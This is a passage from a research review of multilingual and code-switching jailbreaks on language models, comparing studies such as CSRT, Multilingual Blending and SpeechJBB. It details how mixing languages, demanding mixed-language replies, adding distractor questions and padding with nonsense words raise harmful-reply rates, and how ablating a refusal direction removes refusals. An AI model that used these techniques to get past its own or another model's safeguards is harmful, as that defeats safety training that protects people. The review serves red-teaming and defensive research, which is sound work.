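On all three, a plain translation into Korean or Javanese worked better than either kind of mixing. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude 3 on these requests, since most of MultiJail comes from Anthropic's public red-teaming data. That would explain the low rates overall, but not why translation beat mixing. An untested possibility is that the mixed prompts kept enough English, about a fifth of their text, for a model trained on the English originals to recognize them.

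The sandwich result for Claude 3 Opus is also far below the 28% that Upadhayay and Behzadan reported, though they had tuned the prompt and used different questions, some of them mild.

### What changes CSRT's success rate

Yoo and colleagues varied the number of languages that GPT-4o had to work with. They made prompts from every possible set of two, four, six, eight or ten of the MultiJail languages, 511 sets in all, and tried them on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Success rose with the number of languages and was highest with all ten. (This makes 160,965 prompts, although the abstract mentions 16,000 samples.)

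Some of the rise in this test could come from the low-resource languages rather than the number of languages. Three of the ten languages are low-resource, so a larger set is more likely to include at least one of them. The chance is 53% for sets of two, 83% for sets of four, and 100% for sets of eight or ten.

In a second test, Yoo and colleagues kept the number of languages at six and varied which ones they used. They gave English a weight of 0, high-resource languages 1, medium-resource languages 2 and low-resource languages 3, then added up the weights for each set. The totals ranged from 7 to 15, and success rose with the total. But every set with a total of 7 includes English and no set with a total of 15 does, so the increase could come from adding lower-resource languages, leaving English out, or both.

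CSRT's success also depended on who translated the requests. When GPT-4o translated the English requests before mixing them, the average success rate on the six models fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, almost exactly the rate for native speakers' Javanese translations with no mixing. Average comprehension rose from 74% to 85%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the human translators used slang and indirect wording, while GPT-4o's translations were plainer and easier for a model to recognise as harmful. On ChatGPT, Deng and colleagues had found that machine translations succeeded slightly more often than human ones.

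The kind of request also made a difference. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rates were:

| Category | Requests | English | Javanese | Sandwich | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38 | 0.00% | 2.63% | 2.37% | 7.63% |
| Bias | 51 | 1.96% | 3.92% | 5.85% | 17.06% |
| Violent crime | 183 | 18.52% | 25.14% | 24.19% | 32.13% |
| Non-violent crime | 111 | 24.32% | 26.84% | 24.86% | 30.45% |
| Unethical behaviour | 30 | 20.00% | 17.00% | 35.41% | 29.33% |
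| Undesired information | 39 | 7.69% | 10.26% | 13.49% | 15.13% |

(Some requests belong to more than one category.) Bias stands out because Javanese alone hardly raised the rate, while CSRT raised it to 17%, so on this model mixing languages had an effect that translation alone did not. However, the categories are small, and the sandwich attack did better than CSRT on unethical behaviour.

### Multilingual Blending

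Song and colleagues chose their requests more strictly, leaving out any that a model could answer without doing harm. For example, they rejected a question about which bicycle locks protect best against theft. They used 120 requests from MultiJail and two other collections, with twenty in each of six categories.

To mix a request, Song and colleagues' software splits it into words and translates each word into a language picked at random from a fixed set. Translating words without their context can easily spoil the sentence's meaning, so the software translates the mixture back into English and keeps it only if its meaning is close enough to the original. Song and colleagues also told the model to reply in the same mixture of languages, then translated the replies into English and ran them through an automated toxicity scorer. Yoo and colleagues had not asked for mixed-language replies, and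 the models in their CSRT experiment tended to reply in English.

The headline rates of 67.23% on GPT-3.5 and 40.34% on GPT-4o are each the highest from more than fifty mixtures. They come from different mixtures, and the one that did best on GPT-3.5 reached 31.93% on GPT-4o. Picking the highest of many results also favours those that were high by chance. The average on GPT-4o was about 22%, still well above the highest rate for a single language, 5.83%.

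Five open models gave more harmful replies to mixed requests too. Each range below covers the same three mixtures of four languages, nearly all of them widely used European languages:

| Model | English | Three mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.67% | 46.67–57.46% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 18.33–31.09% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.33% | 33.33–42.37% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 3.33% | 26.27–36.13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.83% | 15.00–27.73% |
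| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.33% | 14.17–24.37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.67% | 11.76–14.17% |

Llama 3 8B was the safest model tested, but Song and colleagues warn against attributing this to better safety training, because the model could reply only in English and ignored the instruction to mix languages. In the CSRT experiment, which had no such instruction, Llama gave harmful replies more often than GPT-4o did.

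### The effect of a mixed reply

Song and colleagues tested the two halves of their method separately, with a mixed request or a mixed reply but not both. These are averages over three mixtures, apart from the first row, which is the ordinary English baseline:

| Language of request | Language of reply | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| English | Mixed | 22.8% | 0.0% |
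| Mixed | English | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 53.8% | 29.7% |

Asking GPT-4o for a mixed-language reply had no effect when the request was in English, because the model refused straight away. When the request was also mixed, asking for a mixed reply more than doubled the success rate. Over half of the effect on GPT-4o therefore depends on the form of the reply, so a user who asks a mixed question but wants an ordinary English answer is much less likely to get a harmful answer than the headline figures suggest.

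The row with a mixed request and an English reply is the fairest comparison with CSRT, and the two studies tested the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, mixing the request added 13 points in Multilingual Blending and 12 in CSRT. These increases are close, even though the studies used different requests, mixing methods and judges, and their English baselines were 14 points apart. On GPT-3.5, the increases were 35 and 14 points respectively, so the agreement on GPT-4o could be partly luck.

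### Four languages or ten

In Multilingual Blending the success rate peaked at around four languages, whereas in CSRT it went on rising up to ten. Song and colleagues built up three mixtures one language at a time, from two languages to six:

| Number of languages | GPT-3.5, mean of three | GPT-4o, mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 48.2% | 17.7% |
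| 6 | 47.4% | 16.0% |

The peak is small and falls at three, four or five languages, depending on the mixture and the model. Averaged over the three mixtures, GPT-3.5's rate barely changes as languages are added. Song and colleagues ran some of the same mixtures in more than one experiment, and the rates differed by up to four points between experiments, about as much as most of the differences in the table. The only clear change is on GPT-4o, between two and three languages. Differences between rows may also come from the characteristics of the added language rather than the number of languages.

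If the drop after four or five languages is real, a likely reason is that word-by-word translation loses more of the meaning with every extra language. Song and colleagues stopped at six because valid mixtures were becoming hard to find. For one of the three mixtures, the percentages imply 117 requests with two languages but only 111 with six, so they probably dropped some requests that had no valid version. With more than five languages, GPT-3.5 sometimes tried to translate the question into English instead of answering it. The model also had to reply in all of those languages.

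CSRT avoids most of these difficulties. GPT-4o wrote each prompt from ten complete translations, so it could produce coherent text. English made up the largest share of the prompt, and the target model could answer in English. A prompt made this way from ten languages may therefore have been easier to follow than one whose words were translated separately into six. The two results can both be true, since mixing more languages seems to help the attacker as long as the target model can still interpret the request. No experiment has tested both methods on the same requests while varying the number of languages.

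### Mixtures of common languages

An attacker doesn't need rare languages. Song and colleagues grouped four-language mixtures by how well Common Crawl covers the languages in them, with these average rates:

| Languages in the mixture | Mixtures tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3 | 47.9% | 16.7% |
| Medium-resource | 3 | 55.2% | 25.5% |
| Low-resource | 1 | 50.8% | 26.7% |
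| Extremely low-resource | 3 | 57.8% | 29.4% |
| One from each band | 3 | 54.9% | 29.5% |

On GPT-4o, the mixtures of high-resource languages succeeded nearly three times as often as the worst single language. Two of the three mixtures contained only major Western European languages, and they succeeded 20.00% and 13.45% of the time. Models are trained on plenty of text in each of those languages and refuse most harmful requests in them, so a shortage of training data in any one language can't fully explain why the mixtures succeed.

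The rest of the table is less reliable because some languages are mislabeled. Song and colleagues list Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian as extremely low-resource, though all three are widely used on the web. They list Luxembourgish, which has a few hundred thousand speakers, as high-resource. The table is therefore weak evidence for a rise from the high-resource mixtures to the others, though the rise may be real and matches what CSRT and the single-language studies found.

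### Word structure and language family

The same problem undermines Song and colleagues' conclusion that combining language types makes an attack more effective against advanced models. They sorted languages by how they build words. Isolating languages such as Chinese hardly change their words, fusional languages such as Spanish use endings that each carry several pieces of grammatical information, and agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together separate endings with one meaning each. On GPT-4o, mixtures of a single type averaged 23% to 24%, whichever type it was, and mixtures that combined types averaged 35%.

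However, the paper puts many of the languages in the wrong group. It labels Polish, Bulgarian, Croatian and Catalan as agglutinative, though linguists class all four as fusional, and it labels Latvian, which has many case endings, as isolating. It gives Finnish as an example of an agglutinative language in the text but lists it as fusional in the language list. Several of the "single-type" mixtures thus already combined types. On GPT-3.5, the combined mixtures averaged only about one point more than the fusional ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that word structure matters.

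The result for language families looks stronger:

| Families in the mixture | Mixtures tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic only | 3 | 41.9% | 9.7% |
| Romance only | 1 | 40.3% | 10.9% |
| Slavic only | 3 | 46.0% | 13.4% |
| Several families | 3 | 53.8% | 29.7% |

Song and colleagues also misclassify some languages. Two of their three Slavic mixtures contain Lithuanian, a Baltic language, and their discussion of single languages places Irish and Greek outside the Indo-European family, to which both belong. But the Germanic and Romance mixtures are labelled correctly, and on GPT-4o their rates are about a third of those for the several-family mixtures. This gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Different alphabets don't explain it either, since one of the several-family mixtures used only the Latin alphabet and still reached 27%.

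Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise harmful prompts more easily when the mixed languages are related, because related languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from ten mixtures, and nobody has repeated the test with a correct classification.

### Mixed languages in speech

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) applied word-level mixing to models that accept spoken input. They started from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and translated it from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then wrote mixed versions for all ten pairs of the five languages, replacing roughly half of the words in one language with words from the other. Native speakers checked the sentences, and a speech synthesiser converted them to audio.

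These prompts are closer to the way bilingual people talk than the prompts in the two text studies. Each contains only two languages, and one of them supplies the grammar throughout. When one of the two is English, the other always supplies the grammar.

The researchers tested nine models and sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers, and "deflections", meaning replies that neither refused nor addressed the request. GPT-4.1 was the judge model. The averages over the nine models were:

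| Spoken request | Refused | Deflected | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% |
| English and another language | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference to the rate of harmful answers. Mixing two non-English languages raised it by 4.5 points, but this overstates the effect of mixing. The one-language average includes English, in which the models were typically safest, while the pairs in the last row exclude it. Ceccatelli and colleagues give no separate average for the four non-English languages, but it could be at most 20.5%, which assumes that no English request succeeded. Mixing therefore accounts for between 0.4 and 4.5 points of the increase.

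The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | One language | With English | Without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.72% | 2.58% | 7.92% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.60% | 3.75% | 14.17% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.20% | 7.25% | 12.33% |
| GPT-4o audio | 6.80% | 7.75% | 16.83% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.80% | 10.75% | 15.67% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.60% | 24.00% | 27.83% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.20% | 29.75% | 33.00% |
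| SALMoNN | 24.80% | 19.50% | 10.67% |
| Voxtral | 46.80% | 47.75% | 49.83% |

The order of the three conditions holds in full for six of the nine models, although Ceccatelli and colleagues write that it holds across models. Adding English slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3n, and both kinds of mixing lowered it on SALMoNN. On the other eight models, mixtures without English produced harmful answers more often than single languages did, and the rate at least doubled for GPT-4o, Gemini and Gemma 3n. The drop in refusals for mixtures without English was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

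Mixtures without English drew about 12 percentage points fewer refusals than single languages. Most of that drop went to deflections (about seven points) rather than harmful answers (fewer than five). The judge was also least reliable on these mixtures, agreeing with human annotators on 76.7% of replies, compared with 85% overall. Most of the disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or a harmful answer.

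The 100 harmless requests help to distinguish safety failures from poor understanding. The models answered 70.9% of these requests when they were in one language but only 55.7% when they were in a mixture without English. Deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models clearly found the mixtures harder to follow. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poorer understanding alone should have made harmful answers rarer, because a model that misunderstands a request can't usefully answer it. They conclude that the safety training must have weakened as well, because harmful answers became more common.

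In a further test, the researchers inserted meaningless but pronounceable words around the sensitive terms. When these words made the prompts 50% longer, the average rate of harmful answers across all fifteen language settings rose from 18.4% to 24.6%. The gap between single languages and mixtures without English shrank to about two percentage points, so the nonsense words had a larger effect than mixing languages.

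English also makes a difference in the text experiments, at least for pairs of languages. When Song and colleagues mixed English with Chinese, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 4.17% of requests, compared with 3.33% for Chinese alone. For a pair of European languages without English, the rate was 12.50%. These results cover only one mixture of each kind, but together with the speech results they suggest that pairing English with one other language, the most common subject of code-switching research, is among the weaker forms of the attack.

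## Why refusal fails on mixed-language prompts

Researchers have offered several explanations for why models answer mixed-language requests that they would refuse in English. Some concern how developers train models, and others concern the layout of the prompt. The most recent work measures what happens inside the model. The explanations are compatible, and the experiments so far do little to distinguish them.

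### Ability spreads further than refusal

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues proposed two general causes of jailbreaks, one of which they called mismatched generalisation. Pre-training gives a model abilities across a much wider range of text than safety training covers, so the model can understand some inputs that it has not been trained to refuse. Low-resource languages are an obvious example, and Yong and colleagues explained their results this way.

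Models refuse most harmful requests written in a single common language, but even mixtures of these languages draw harmful replies, so the weakness must come from the mixing. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that developers did their safety training mainly in English, then in other languages one at a time, and never in mixtures. They inferred this from the models' replies, without inside knowledge of the training.

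If mismatched generalisation explains the failure, refusal should fall much further than understanding when a prompt changes from English to a mixture of languages. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, refusals of harmful requests fell by 43 points, while the share of relevant replies to harmless questions fell by only 16, from 97% to 81%.

A stricter check uses only the harmful requests. On average, 45.8% of replies to the mixed prompts contained no refusal, and 25.6% were irrelevant to the request. Even if none of the irrelevant replies contained a refusal, 45.8 − 25.6 = 20.2% of all replies would still be relevant and contain no refusal. For English requests, that share was at most 2.5%. If the judge model labelled the replies correctly, misunderstanding therefore explains only some of the drop in refusals. Song and colleagues reached a similar view by reading the replies in their own experiment.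 They found most of them relevant even when the mixture was complex, though they give no count.

Mismatched generalisation is hard to test as an explanation because outsiders rarely know what the safety data contained, so it can be made to fit almost any successful jailbreak. A proper test would train a model to refuse prompts in some language mixtures, then check whether it also refuses them in mixtures left out of training.

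### An instruction to answer everything

The other cause Wei and colleagues identified was competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One attack in their study made the model begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase, which made a refusal unlikely to follow. The sandwich attack's instruction to answer each question in its own language may have a similar effect, because declining even one question would violate it.

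If this account is right, the instruction should help the attacker in any language, including English, and removing it should weaken the attack. The English distractor prompts fit the first prediction, since they worked without any foreign language. There is little evidence on the second. Upadhayay and Behzadan removed the instruction from an early prompt for LLaMA-2, and the model went from declining the harmful question to replacing it with a harmless one. Neither version got a harmful answer, so the comparison can't show whether the instruction helps.

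The instruction to answer several questions is not essential. CSRT prompts contain only one request, yet they outperform the sandwich attack on most models.

The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment in which Song and colleagues mixed the request and the required reply separately. Their results make it possible to work out what the combined rate would be if the two effects simply added up:

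| Model | Expected if the effects add up | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 30% |

The instruction to reply in a mix of languages weakened refusal by itself on GPT-3.5, as competing objectives would predict, but on GPT-4o it seems to matter only once something else has weakened refusal. This pattern could also arise because models learn their stock refusals in one language at a time, and may be less likely to produce them when the reply has to switch languages within a sentence.

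### Attention Blink

In psychology, the attentional blink is people's tendency to miss the second of two targets when it comes soon after the first. Upadhayay and Behzadan borrowed the name for their explanation, "Attention Blink", in which a model given two tasks in different languages prioritises the main one and neglects the other. In a sandwich prompt, the main task would be answering the questions in their languages, and the neglected one would presumably be detecting that one of the questions is harmful.

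Upadhayay and Behzadan's evidence is largely what the models reported about themselves. After sending a complex multilingual question, they asked the model what its primary focus had been. In most cases it replied that its task was to answer the questions in the languages used, which nearly restates the instruction in the prompt. A language model will produce a plausible account of its own processing whether or not it is accurate, and they don't report whether the models answered differently when the attack failed.

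The analogy to the attentional blink also fits the results badly. A person who experiences a blink misses the second target, but the models answered the harmful question, sometimes in detail. A blink should also have been likely with the early three-question prompt, which ended with the harmful question, yet the replies to it were harmless. In people, the blink depends on timing, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model because the model has the whole prompt available for every token it writes.

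The simpler claim that extra tasks weaken refusal may still be true. If so, a prompt with five questions should draw more harmful replies than a prompt with one, even when both have the same length and languages. The distractor results support some role for extra tasks, but those prompts were also longer than the plain requests. Upadhayay and Behzadan leave analysis of the models' attention layers to future work.

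### English text and prompt length

Upadhayay and Behzadan noticed that English text in the prompt or the reply tended to restore refusals. LLaMA-2 often opened its reply in English and then declined the harmful question. Claude 3 Opus refused when the instruction was in English and answered when it was in another language. In their examples, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer either way, but a vaguer one when the prompt contained English. They propose that English activates "safety training neurons", but they did not measure any neurons, and Bard answered harmful questions despite an English instruction. Their evidence consists of individual examples, with no success rates comparing cases with and without English.

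Song and colleagues supply some rates, because one of their three series of growing mixtures contained English at every step. These are averages over the five steps:

| Series | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| With English, mostly high-resource | 35.9% | 7.9% |
| Without English, high-resource | 43.7% | 19.2% |
| Without English, medium-resource | 59.3% | 22.9% |

The series with English was the safest on both models, but its other languages also differed from those in the other series. The Germanic mixtures make a tighter comparison because their remaining languages are closely related, and among them English made almost no difference. On GPT-4o, the two mixtures with English succeeded 8.33% and 10.00% of the time, and the one without it succeeded 10.83% of the time. On GPT-3.5, the mixture without English tied for the lowest success rate.

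English can even help the attacker, as it did when Deng and colleagues put an English jailbreak instruction before each request. The effect of English probably depends on which part of the prompt is written in it.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also suggest that a token limit may prevent the safety mechanism from assessing longer text. Their evidence is that longer sandwiches worked better, but those also contained more questions and more languages. A literal limit is also unlikely because Gemini Pro accepted 30,720 tokens, and nine short questions would use only a small fraction of that.

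A weaker version of this claim is more believable. The harmful words make up less of a longer prompt and may have less influence on whether the model refuses. The nonsense words that Ceccatelli and colleagues added to spoken prompts fit this, but they don't test length alone because they are also unfamiliar text. Length is hard to hold constant in any multilingual experiment because models usually split words in low-resource languages into more tokens than English words. A translated request can be much longer for the model even when it looks the same length on the page.

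### Uncertainty about the first word

Song and colleagues looked for a sign of confusion in the way replies begin. Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of token *x*, and the sum runs over all available tokens. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, entropy is zero when one token is certain and ln *n* when *n* tokens are equally likely. If a model gives one token a 98% probability of coming first and another token 2%, its first-token entropy is about 0.10.

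They averaged this value over safe and unsafe replies, in three single languages and in three mixtures of four languages. The ranges were:

| Replies | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, one language | 0.11–0.56 | 0.35–0.70 |
| Unsafe, one language | 0.81–1.18 | 1.13–2.02 |
| Safe, mixed languages | 1.12–1.41 | 1.19–1.42 |
| Unsafe, mixed languages | 1.45–1.61 | 1.55–1.63 |

Song and colleagues read the higher values for mixed-language replies as low confidence, which could lead to unsafe output. They also note that the model has more words to choose from when it may use several languages, but they treat this as one more source of difficulty. This wider choice of words could account for most of the increase, even if the model is no less certain about what is safe.

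Take a model that is certain to refuse but equally likely to begin in any of four languages, with one opening word in each. Its entropy is

−4 × (0.25 × ln 0.25) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The values for safe mixed-language replies run from 1.12 to 1.42, so a completely firm refusal could produce numbers like these. If each opening word belongs to only one language, the total splits into two parts:

*H*(first word) = *H*(language) + average *H*(word, given the language)

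Only the second part could reflect doubt about whether to answer, and it also includes harmless choices of wording. Song and colleagues report only the total.

Comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same mixture is more useful, because the languages are the same in both. Unsafe replies had higher entropy in all six cases, by 0.20 to 0.37. But the entropy may be higher simply because the model answered, since refusals tend to start with a few stock phrases, while answers can start in many ways.

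The values for unsafe replies in a single language are close to anecdotal because, judging by the success rates, each comes from one to four replies. The highest, 2.02, seems to come from a single reply in Japanese.

### The refusal direction

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure something closer to the decision whether to refuse. Each layer of the model represents each token in the prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refused and answered prompts differ along one direction in these activations.

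To find it, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and subtract one average from the other:

**r** = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

They do this at several layers and token positions and keep the version whose removal reduces refusals the most. The refusal score of a new prompt is the projection of its activations **h** onto the direction:

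score = (**h** · **r**) ÷ ‖**r**‖

An example with invented numbers, and two activations instead of thousands, shows what the score does. Suppose that harmful English prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the score is 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second:

| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (5, 2) | 5.2 |
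| Harmless, English | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| Harmful, mixed languages | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Harmless, mixed languages | (−1, 0) | −0.8 |

If this model refuses whenever the score is above 2.7, halfway between the two English averages, it answers the harmful mixed-language prompt. That prompt still scores 3 points higher than its harmless counterpart, so the information that would justify a refusal is present, but the scores of both mixed-language prompts have shifted down.

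*Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026) measured the score on real mixed-language prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the mean was +3.6 for 167 prompts that the model refused and −1.2 for 164 that it answered. The two groups' scores overlap somewhat. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares their distributions, was 0.766, which implies that the best single cut-off would put about 88% of prompts on the correct side if the groups were equally large.

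The measurement shows a strong correlation between the score and refusals, but it doesn't establish Cahyono's conclusion that the score is "the actual decision variable" behind them. Cahyono altered the prompts to lower the score, which also made them stranger and probably harder to understand. Either of those effects, rather than the lower score, could have stopped the refusals.

Interventions give better evidence of cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, removed the direction from several open models' activations, after which the models complied with most harmful requests. Adding the direction instead lowered compliance, which fell to zero in most languages on one model. These results show that the direction influences refusal, but not that a low score is why mixed-language prompts succeed.

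### Whether languages share the direction

Wang and colleagues found that most of the languages they tested share a refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and calculated directions from several of them. Removing the English direction broke refusal in the other languages too. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai also broke refusal across languages, with compliance rising to around 90% or higher. If each language had its own refusal direction instead, a mixed prompt might activate several of them weakly and none strongly.

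Yoruba, the only language in the set in which safety behaviour was very weak to begin with, was the exception. Gemma 2 9B complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 0.4% in English. Adding the English direction reduced the Yoruba rate only to 28%.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which the model complied, first unaltered and then after removal of a direction calculated from each language:

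| Language of the request | Unaltered | English removed | Belarusian removed | Tajik removed | Bashkir removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 33.2% | 5.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 71.9% | 43.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 72.2% |

The English and Belarusian directions worked in almost every language, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. Ivanova concludes that languages share a refusal direction to varying degrees, and that directions from languages with very weak safety behaviour do not reliably change refusal in any language. The second conclusion is too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. The Tajik and Bashkir results are probably weaker because the model seldom refuses in those languages,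 so harmful prompts in them give a poor estimate of the direction. The choice of layer may also matter, since the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers after the layer Ivanova measured.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model. But *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that English activations could restore refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, within limits that depended on how the model behaved beforehand. Both findings can be true, because a model may have a refusal mechanism that works in Hausa but that Hausa prompts hardly activate.

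Researchers still disagree about why they don't activate it. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. But their measure of separation doesn't reliably predict safety. On Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that the model often represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. They tested three models in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, where the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. They also scored the low-resource prompts along a direction calculated from high-resource languages. In most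 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. The scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards, much as in the invented example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but lower-resource languages needed a larger addition, and the models still answered some prompts.

One weakness is that the harmless prompts were general requests, not matched by topic to the harmful ones. The score might therefore partly reflect topic, such as weapons versus cookery, which is easier to detect than harmful intent. But Aziz and colleagues showed that removing the same direction reduces refusals, so the score can't reflect topic alone.

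These studies of sharing used prompts in one language at a time, so applying their results to mixtures is an inference, though a reasonable one for mixtures that include low-resource languages. Models refuse reliably in French, German and similar languages, so refusal would fail on a mixture of these only if the mixing itself lowered the score. The single-language results can't show whether it does.

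### Fewer refusals, worse answers

A harmful reply requires two things: the model must not refuse, and it must understand the request well enough to give a useful answer. Roughly,

attack success rate = share not refused × share of those replies that are useful to the attacker

As a model's command of a language gets weaker, the first share tends to rise and the second to fall. With invented numbers:

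| Model's command of the language | Not refused | Useful, if not refused | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Good | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Fair | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Very poor | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The success rate peaks in the middle, which matches Yong and colleagues' finding that Zulu worked better for attacks than Hmong or Guarani.

Mixing languages may ease this trade-off for the attacker, since the CSRT prompts of Yoo and colleagues drew fewer refusals and more relevant replies than prompts in Javanese. In a mixed sentence, words in a language the model knows well can make up for words in one it knows poorly.

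Multiplying the gains in non-refusal and relevance gives a predicted average success rate of about 37% for CSRT, but the measured rate was 30%. The formula is inexact partly because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal.

Better models could make mixed-language prompts either more or less harmful. A model that understands low-resource languages better gives more useful answers to whatever it fails to refuse, so poor comprehension no longer limits the harm. But Yoo and colleagues found that, within each open model family, larger models both understood mixed prompts better and gave fewer harmful replies.

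### An experiment to separate the causes

The existing studies change several features of a prompt at once. A cleaner design would keep the same harmful request in the middle of the prompt and vary four features independently:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Languages | everything in English; everything in one other language; the request in that language with English around it; the request in that language with several languages around it |
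| Number of questions | one; five |
| Length in tokens | short; long |
| Instruction to answer everything | absent; present |

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 kinds of prompt. In the one-question version, statements of about the same length would replace the other four questions. For example, "A spider has eight legs" would replace "How many legs does a spider have?" The long versions would add more harmless statements in the languages already present. The number of questions, the prompt length and the languages could then be varied independently.

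The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Change that should raise the success rate |
|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | several languages around the request instead of one, even in a short prompt with one question and no instruction |
| Competing objectives | adding the instruction, in any language |
| Attention Blink | five questions instead of one, especially in different languages |
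| English revives refusal | replacing the English around the request with another language |
| Length weakens refusal | a longer prompt, whatever its languages and number of questions |

With 300 requests in each of 32 layouts, the experiment would need 9,600 prompts, far fewer than Yoo and colleagues generated. At a success rate of 30%, the sampling error in the difference between short and long prompts would be about one percentage point. Running harmless requests through the same layouts would show how much of any change came from the model understanding the prompts poorly.

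On an open model, researchers could also record the refusal score of every prompt. If mixing lowered both the score and the refusal rate, they could raise each mixed prompt's score to the level of its English version and run it again. They would include the harmless requests to check that the model hadn't begun to refuse everything. If refusals of harmful requests returned to the English rate, the lower score would account for the failure. If they didn't, mixing must also weaken refusal in a way the score doesn't capture.

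## How harmful replies are counted across languages

An experiment with 9,600 prompts would need automated judging, because few research groups have annotators who can read every language involved. Most published studies of mixed-language prompts have also used it. Usually, a translation tool turns each reply into English, a judge scores it, a threshold converts the score into a yes or a no, and the researchers combine those labels into a percentage, the attack success rate. An error at any step can look like a difference between languages.

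### Translating the reply

A judge that sees only a translation can misread a mixed-language reply. Suppose a model answers a gardening question with "Rhubarb leaves enthalten Gift", which mixes English and German and means that rhubarb leaves contain poison. If a translation tool treats "Gift" as an English word, the translation will be "Rhubarb leaves contain a gift", and the judge will miss the warning. Such mistakes can also make a harmless reply look dangerous. They are more likely with word-level mixing than with a sandwich reply, where each answer stays in one language and researchers can translate it separately.

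Song and colleagues checked the meaning of their mixed requests, but they describe no similar check on the translated replies. Yoo and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the models they tested tended to answer in English. Their judge, GPT-4o, received each reply untranslated, along with the mixed request and its English translation.

Leaving a mixed-language reply untranslated carries a different risk, which Upadhayay and Behzadan tested on replies to their sandwich prompts. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo each rated their own replies, and GPT-4 rated both sets. The models scored the replies from 0 to 100 on six factors: degree of harm, potential danger, misleading information, accuracy, offensive content and disregard for ethics. They scored them once in the original mix of languages and once after translating them into English themselves.

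All three models gave the translations higher scores on average than the untranslated replies, and GPT-4's scores rose the most. GPT-4 scored the untranslated replies higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo did but lower than Gemini Pro did. Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that models have trouble recognising harmful content in a mixture of languages.

That is plausible, but they report no human scores for this comparison, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. They also didn't include a separate set of harmless replies, which would have shown whether translation raises scores for all replies. The accuracy score could also rise simply because the judge understood the answer better.

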